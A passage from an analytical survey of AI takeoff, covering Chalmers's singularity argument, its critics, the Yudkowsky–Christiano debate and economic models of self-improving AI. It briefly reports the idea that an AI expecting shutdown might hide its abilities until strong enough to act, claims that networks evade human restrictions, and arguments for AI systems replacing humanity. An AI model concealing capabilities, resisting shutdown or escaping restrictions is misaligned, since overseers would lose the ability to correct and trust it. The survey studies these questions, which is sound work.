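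The distinction still matters for judging a fast takeoff. If a team builds an obedient superintelligence in six months and uses it to permanently impose its own mediocre ideals, S has turned out well and F badly. Someone who considered only extinction risk would call this outcome a success.

### Power, consent and self-determination

The distribution of power concerns how many people have a real say in what happens. The forum post *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* imagines a small group with the power to steer the future and asks how it could use that power without the result being "deeply tragic". The post dismisses an immediate worldwide vote to settle every aspect of the future as unrealistic. Such a vote seems democratic, but it would also leave later generations nothing to decide.

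When a technology is dangerous, spreading power over it widely means more people can misuse it. Power is also far from equal today. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. It makes sense to compare the distribution of power a transition would produce with today's as well as with an ideal one.

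Consent concerns how an outcome comes about. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Moravec said that "progress is inflicted on people", as natural evolution is. Sutton also welcomes AI successors but told Patel that change should be voluntary.

It is hard to say whose consent would be enough. Billions of people will never all agree about AI, so every policy imposes something on someone. Rapid development exposes unwilling people to danger, and a ban forcibly stops others from using a technology they want. Many free individual choices also do not always add up to a collective choice, as the possibility of gradual disempowerment shows. A fair procedure can make a decision legitimate even for those who voted against it, but no existing procedure gives everyone in the world a vote.

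People who value self-determination in itself want humanity to run its own affairs even if AI would run them better. Others want human control only as a safeguard, which would be unnecessary once AI systems had proved trustworthy. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that we should worry mainly about the wrong kind of handoff to AI and aim for the right kind. People might hand decisions to systems that roughly mirror human values, or to systems that reason carefully about philosophy. The objection to valuing self-determination in itself is strongest when bad decisions hurt others. An adult may reasonably turn down a wiser guardian, but a health ministry that turned down better advice would risk its patients' lives.

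### Reversibility

A transition is reversible to the extent that people can still correct their mistakes afterwards. MacAskill's closest concept is "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would probably face very little existential risk, hold many moral outlooks, keep many futures open and make major decisions carefully. He argues that committing to one future now would be a great mistake because we know so little about which futures are best.

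But keeping options open includes keeping dangerous ones open, such as building an uncontrollable AI later. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, because a society that waits until it is wiser may make a better decision, but people it could have cured will die in the meantime.

### Would worthy successors be a loss?

Most of these criteria assume that only human interests count. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe is broader because it covers intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI systems built here. If those systems flourished after humanity was gone, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

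According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec called producing artificial offspring that surpass us the most exalted role he could imagine for humanity. In a debate, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accused him of describing the genocide of biological humanity, and Moravec replied that no species lasts forever. This is a poor answer, because the fact that everyone dies does not excuse killing anyone.

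The Futurist (1999) quotes him as expecting the machines to "share our goals and values". In 2026 he sounded less sure. Infobae reports his view that neural networks already get around the restrictions people place on them and will act independently.

Sutton reached a similar position, telling Patel that succession to AI or to enhanced humans is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation represents a united humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if every step is right, the argument supports only a prediction, and Sutton accepted that the results could be good or bad. He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror. Patel replied that kinship does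 not guarantee a good outcome, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He wanted people to give AI systems sound values, such as honesty, as parents try to do with children.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes the moral case more carefully. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to make future lives worse, we also have reason to make them much better when we would give up little to do so. He assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds that have everything morally important in human minds, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. Such beings could live better than humans on fewer resources. He concludes that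 the "good and decent thing" would be for humanity to let them take its place. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last.

Shiller identifies three objections a sceptic could raise: artificial minds may be impossible, or impossible to recognise; humans may have some value that nothing can replace; or we may owe little to future generations. He finds the doubt about recognising minds very reasonable. If we cannot tell whether a machine feels anything, we might give up the world to something that has no experiences.

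The Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* contrasts two futures without people. In one, AI factions argue about politics, pursue science and philosophy, and build monuments. In the other, an unconscious machine turns the galaxy into paperclips and does science only to make more of them. An argument for the first future does not support the second. Consciousness alone would not be enough to make a future good, because conscious successors might be miserable or cruel.

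Each side attributes the other's view to bias. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with favouritism towards one's own sex or race. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable are likely to spread. Neither explanation, even if correct, would settle whether replacement would be good.

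### Three outcomes under four criteria

The choice of criterion can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the facts. Consider three imaginary outcomes:

- **Rule by a few:** A fast takeoff produces aligned AI, which soon cures most diseases. A dozen people control it and keep that control permanently.
- **Slow democracy:** Elected governments spread the transition over twenty years. The cures arrive at the end, and five million people a year die who could have lived, 100 million in all.
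- **Replacement:** Conscious, flourishing AI systems take charge. They cure the same diseases just as quickly and care for everyone alive, but people have no more children and humanity dies out.

| Criterion | Rule by a few | Slow democracy | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Joint first | Joint first | Last |
| Welfare of people now alive | First | Last | Second |
| Total value of the long-run future | Last | Second | First |
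| Distribution of power among people | Second | First | Last |

Replacement comes second for people alive today because they keep their health but lose the chance to have children. The long-run ranking assumes that AI lives would be better than human ones, as Shiller expects, and that a democracy would correct more of its mistakes than permanent rulers would. If the AI systems have no experiences, replacement falls from first to last in that ranking.

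The table also treats each outcome as certain, but the fast takeoff might carry some extra risk of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, an extra risk of 1.25 percentage points would mean 100 million expected deaths, as many as in the slow transition. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should therefore prefer the fast takeoff if the extra risk is below 1.25 points. At Bostrom's rate of ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk, avoiding a twenty-year delay justifies an extra risk of only two millionths of a point.

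## Philosophical arguments over whether an intelligence explosion would occur

I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion unquestionable but supported the claim with only a few lines of argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

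1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still expect a slow takeoff. Chalmers thought that "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. This faster timeline depends on the further assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

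Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

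Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Similarly, making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise. This premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence never rises more than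 about 21 percent above where it started.

Chalmers allows for "defeaters", which he defines as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might not want to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed them at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not stop AI+ research, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

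The argument therefore concerns what happens if nobody intervenes. If people deliberately halted AI development at human level, they would not refute it.

An early complaint was that the terms were too vague. According to a report published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in one of his talks. The paper does define them, though it relies on a comparison with mice rather than a measurement. It also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", requiring only some ability, such as programming, that helps systems create successors with more of the same ability. If other abilities that people care about rise along with it, those will explode too. Chalmers accepts that it is an open question whether skill at programming brings skill at science, war or making peace.

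### Thorstad's case against amplification

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Fast growth often levels off, as Modis had objected to Kurzweil. A 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now projects a plateau of about 11 billion. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

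Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find bears on the proportionality thesis. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry used far more labour and money. He expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries are made first, whoever does the research.

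Defenders can accept all of this, because falling productivity doesn't slow progress if research effort rises fast enough to make up for it, as it did for chips. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would add to research effort. The returns to that effort, r, measure whether the increase is enough to outpace the growing difficulty of further improvements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that good estimates of these returns are hard to obtain for frontier AI. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty rises, but not that it would rise fast enough to offset the added effort.

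Bottlenecks are a reason to doubt the words "soon after" in the amplification premise. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Besides ideas, AI research needs chips, factories and electricity, which take time to expand. Even Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a shortage of computing power among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by better software alone.

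*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the answer depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. If AI systems doing research can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully, an explosion in software is possible. If they can't, adding more of them soon achieves little, and an explosion would require research conditions so favourable that a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

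Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a ceiling, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near it. His argument requires only enough rounds of improvement to reach AI++, so a ceiling matters only if it is below that level.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in ability. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If he is right, Chalmers cannot rely on better hardware to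 take AI from one level to the next.

But "linear" depends on the scale. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers's argument has the same weakness. He concedes that if it succeeds on any given measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A more useful measure would be how much AI research a system can do, since the feedback loop depends on that.

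Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observes that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability is relatively small. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without designing any computers. The computers Turing designed also could not design anything themselves, so the example doesn't show even one full cycle of recursive self-improvement.

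Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom gets explosive growth by assuming that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He bases this on the idea that computer capacity had been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but the effort put into improving chips had risen enormously.

Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) answers 26 commentaries on his earlier paper. He expresses "mild disappointment" that none focused on the proportionality thesis, which he had identified as the best place to attack.

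*Rebooting the singularity*, a recent defence of the singularity hypothesis, separates a weak version from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. Davidson and Houlden's estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* illustrate what a limited explosion might look like. They give about a 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Thorstad's objections work best against growth sustained over many orders of magnitude and do much less to rule out a burst of a few years' progress, which could still be too fast for governments to follow.

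### Hanson and Yudkowsky: one project or a whole economy

Chalmers doesn't specify in his premises who would do the improving. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people develop technologies over decades and each invention helps others. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in anything from a few hours to a few years.

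In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the disagreement in a form that evidence could settle. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces through fission. The reaction levels off when k is below 1 and keeps growing when k is above 1.

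Fermi's reactor had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, a rate that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, those emitted immediately, had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky denied that he was arguing by analogy, but the example does show that a small change in one number can change how a feedback loop behaves, and that the delay in each round matters as much as the size of the gain.

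He then described three possibilities for AI. If returns are below 1, self-improvement eventually stops. If they are slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. He attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. If returns are far above 1, one system gets far ahead of everyone else.

Proponents of the gradual view argue that any single AI project is tiny compared with an economy of billions of people, so most of the improvements it uses will come from outside, even after AI reaches human level. Hanson still predicted dramatic growth, with the world economy eventually reaching a doubling time of between a month and a year. His scenario differs from Yudkowsky's more in who holds power at the end than in speed, because many firms and countries would take part.

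Yudkowsky replied, as he had to people who expected progress to follow a steady curve, that the past is a poor guide because it shows only what unimproved human brains achieved. An AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

He also appealed to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence doesn't seem to have required exponentially more natural selection. In a later debate with Paul Christiano, he pointed out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

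Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities and will make easy improvements as soon as they find them. Yudkowsky accepted that deliberate optimisation should make AI progress look somewhat different from evolution's. He still thought that generality could arrive suddenly, because brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants. The human case shows that a leap in ability is possible, but it is only one case, and it came from a process that wasn't aiming at that result.

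### Christiano's weaker version first

Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Its main idea, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, is that if someone can build an impressive machine now, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one earlier, which would still have been useful. Christiano therefore expects weaker AI to transform the economy first, and mediocre self-improvers to come before great ones. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

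Yudkowsky answered that regulation might keep weaker systems from having much effect, so AI could destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car. He added that an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. He also argued that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers didn't enlarge an aeroplane that almost flew, and nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb a few years before Hiroshima.

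He also argued that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI systems, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards. A reactor with a k of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001, even if k rises smoothly.

The Astral Codex Ten essay calls the reactor comparison confusing because discoveries, unlike neutrons, don't disappear. By its reasoning, an AI that keeps finding improvements, however slowly, is already above the threshold. The essay argues that programming assistants had already started the self-improvement loop, and that Yudkowsky needs specific evidence for a large gap between slightly helpful AI and superintelligence.

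Christiano's principle implies that weaker systems will come before stronger ones, but not how long before. He argues that the gap will be years by pointing to other technologies, most of which improved gradually. Yudkowsky cites counterexamples, such as Bitcoin and the Go program AlphaGo. Neither list proves much, because there are so many inventions to choose from.

### Adoption as the limit on speed

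The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best current case that the speed of invention does not determine how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's spread to be similarly limited by how fast people can adapt, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence.

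Their argument challenges the assumption that great intelligence quickly brings great power over the world. It is largely compatible with Chalmers's three premises, because a laboratory could have a superintelligent system that most hospitals and ministries had not yet learned to use.

Two papers give reasons why there might be limits on how much AI can speed up progress. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which some decisions need human judgement. If a tenth of the work needs it, faster AI can speed up the whole by at most ten times. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that must test their hypotheses. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical, against 9.4 when they were digital. Most of that difference comes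 from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long. The simulation therefore shows that intelligence cannot remove a fixed waiting time, but it doesn't measure how slow physical experiments are.

These limits apply least to AI research, where much of the experimental work is digital and a company that invents a tool can start using it the same day. Luuk treats digital domains as the main exception to his argument. Liang's model doesn't cover AI systems that set their own goals, and he thinks AI that learns during a task is the most likely reason his result would fail. The human bottleneck also lasts only as long as people choose to keep making the decisions, and competitors who let AI decide would move faster.

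Slow adoption may not be reassuring either, because people outside the laboratories will have little warning if the economy hardly changes. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo made this argument when they rejected economic growth as a measure of takeoff.

### What the progress of 2020 to 2026 has settled

Some predictions have fared badly. Hanson expected the first human-level AI systems to be emulations of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which now looks too pessimistic. He also wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, a period that ends in 2040.

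Christiano was right that weaker systems would come first and attract a lot of money. In the 2021 debate he expected hundreds of billions of dollars or more to go into AI, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) puts annual spending on AI research and development at $52 billion around 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025. AI already writes most of the code at AI companies, so systems that give mediocre help with self-improvement have come before any that give better help.

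This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who also allowed for smooth progress until the final jump. The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, and eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave somewhat higher odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. Astral Codex Ten had said in advance that such a result should move people only "a little towards Eliezer".

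The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, provided evidence for both gradual and sudden progress. Its score on a standard test of predicting text continued an existing trend, but nobody could tell from the score which new abilities would appear, and users saw them appear suddenly.

El Louadi argues that the record up to November 2025 counts against an explosion because no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement and people had conceived every major new architecture. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But the maximum score on that test is 100, so gains have to shrink as systems approach it. The lack of self-improvement is better evidence, although it was observed in systems that still depended on people to direct the research, and Good and Chalmers were writing about systems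 that don't.

The proportionality thesis remains untested. To test it, researchers would have to hold human effort and computing power fixed and see whether progress still accelerated as AI systems improved AI. Companies have instead increased spending, computing power and their use of AI all at once, so researchers cannot tell from the overall speed of progress how much of it came from AI improving AI.

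## Mathematical and economic models of self-improving AI

Economists and AI researchers have tried to express the dispute over self-improvement in equations. They replace "intelligence" with something easier to measure, usually the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They then work out the conditions under which progress would speed up or fade if AI did the work of reducing that requirement. Because the equations have no term for what the AI systems want or who controls them, they can help estimate how much time a takeoff would leave people to respond, but not whether it would go well.

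### The standard model

Most recent work starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks the efficiency of AI software, A. If developers find a way to get the same performance from half the computing power, A has doubled. In the version that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses, efficiency grows each year by a proportion that depends on two things:

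growth rate of A = E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

E is the amount of research labour, and λ (lambda) describes how well researchers can share out the work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41 percent faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way. β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the rate at which the same researchers can improve it further.

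With a fixed research staff, progress therefore slows as A rises. It stays steady only if the staff keeps growing, as it did in the chip industry.

The equation behaves differently once AI systems do all the research. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

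growth rate of A = a constant × A<sup>λ − β</sup>

Higher efficiency now adds researchers but also uses up the easier ideas. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers matter more and growth speeds up. If β is larger, growth slows down even though AI does all the work.

Solomonoff's model of AI workers speeding up Moore's law corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, which means ideas never get harder to find. Most later work is about what happens when ideas do get harder to find.

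### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. When r is 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and when r is below 1, growth gradually fades.

If research can be split into parallel work with no loss (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as software progress has recently taken to double training efficiency.

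| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 20 | About 3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 | About 14 months |

Twenty doublings would make the software a million times more efficient, while seven would make it only 128 times more efficient. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left, but an explosion with an r of 1.2 is much more likely to run out of it before progress becomes ten times faster.

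*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a similar calculation based on historical averages, with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas economists usually assume λ is at most 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and β also affect how quickly.

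Ord uses r for something else, the power to which A is raised when the equation gives the absolute rather than proportional change in A. That power, here called q, equals 1 + λ − β. It is easy to confuse with r because both pass 1 at the same point, but their values can differ. With a λ of 1, for example, an r of 1.9 corresponds to a q of only 1.47.

An r below 1 would not guarantee a slow takeoff, because full automation could add a huge amount of labour at once. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Dividing this by the number of tokens AI systems now use on a day's research task gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If this extra labour initially made progress only ten times faster, and r was 0.8 and λ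 was 1, progress would slow down from the first day, but efficiency would still double about ten times in the first year. At today's pace, that would take nearly four years.

### How well anyone knows r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* relies on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 with the research organisation Epoch AI. They compared past gains in efficiency with the growth in research labour, which they approximated by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

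Other estimates are similarly uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a central value of 0.83 for computer chess. It also lists Davidson and Houlden's estimate from computer vision data, which has a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

All these numbers cover a period in which computing power grew quickly along with research labour. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r could therefore be lower than the historical record suggests.

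There are also reasons to think r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training on specific skills or better tools. They also measure how much compute it takes to train a system, although the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how much it takes to run one. And they count researchers without considering ability, even though one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

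The existing estimates are mild evidence that r is above 1. They are much weaker evidence about how long r would stay above 1, because economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an explosion would be many times faster.

### Four frictions

The literature discusses four main frictions that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. The value of r accounts only for diminishing returns, so even if r were 1.9, any of the other three could still prevent an explosion.

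Experiments use a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this.

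A related difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli reports a study that retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until companies had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern could instead have arisen because developers expected to have large computers and looked for algorithms suited to them. On this view, developers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms. Researchers cannot tell from the historical data which explanation is right, since the stock of chips never stopped growing.

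If some tasks resist automation, a spurt of progress could soon end, because the steps that AI cannot speed up would come to limit the whole process. Some steps also have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do would not necessarily stop an explosion if AI took over those tasks quickly enough. A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three economists found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But researchers lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks would hold up the rest.

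The clearest example of a slow process is a training run, which can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by making training more efficient, or avoid it by improving a model they have already trained. Nobody has good evidence on how much time these methods can save.

### Generation time

Ord shows how much depends on the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to build its successor. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but in reality a system has to finish its successor before that successor can start on the next one.

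Ord shows that if every round of self-improvement takes the same time, ability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains become. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

Growth could still be faster than any exponential. Suppose a system's ability starts at 2 and each six-month round squares it. It reaches 4 after six months, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion after two and a half years. In a continuous model, gains that grow like this reach infinity in finite time. With a fixed generation time, ability stays finite, though the difference might matter little to people living through those years.

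To reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the second takes a quarter of a year and the third a ninth, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months. Hans Moravec had found this difference when he refined Solomonoff's model. Chip speed that rose in proportion to the number of generations would not produce a singularity, but speed that rose with the square of that number would. Ord adds that the size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the total grows without limit.

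He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it will probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself doesn't change.

Ord therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it levels off when the systems approach some limit on their ability.

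Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Ord's argument makes that very unlikely, but it is a much weaker argument against years of progress being compressed into months. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

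Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise in advance. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing this pattern would never take the measure to infinity in a finite time. Unless researchers know the form of the underlying equation, they cannot tell from measurements over a limited period how growth will continue. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, since these may reveal more than another growth rate.

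### Feedback through the wider economy

The models discussed so far assume a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's models also include the money that AI earns, which can pay for more chips. His 2023 framework, which centres on computing power, was one of the first formal models of takeoff. He based on it his forecast that takeoff would be fast but without a sudden leap.

Cunningham's 2026 paper with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek treats the economy as a network in which progress in one area speeds up progress in others. In their model, AI's feedback loops can sustain an acceleration if their strengths add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and a chip-investment loop with a strength of 0.5 could sustain an acceleration together, but neither could alone.

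An acceleration that depended on investment would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, because companies would have to build factories, power supplies and data centres. It would also be easier to interrupt, because construction needs planning permission and improving an algorithm does not. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

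### The 15 percent threshold

The standard calculation of r assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much improvements in AI must raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power, which is a more useful question while people still do part of the research.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

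- **The return to research:** how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. They estimate that each has roughly tripled every year, which gives a value of 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability:** about 6.5. This means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **The effect of capability on research:** the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.

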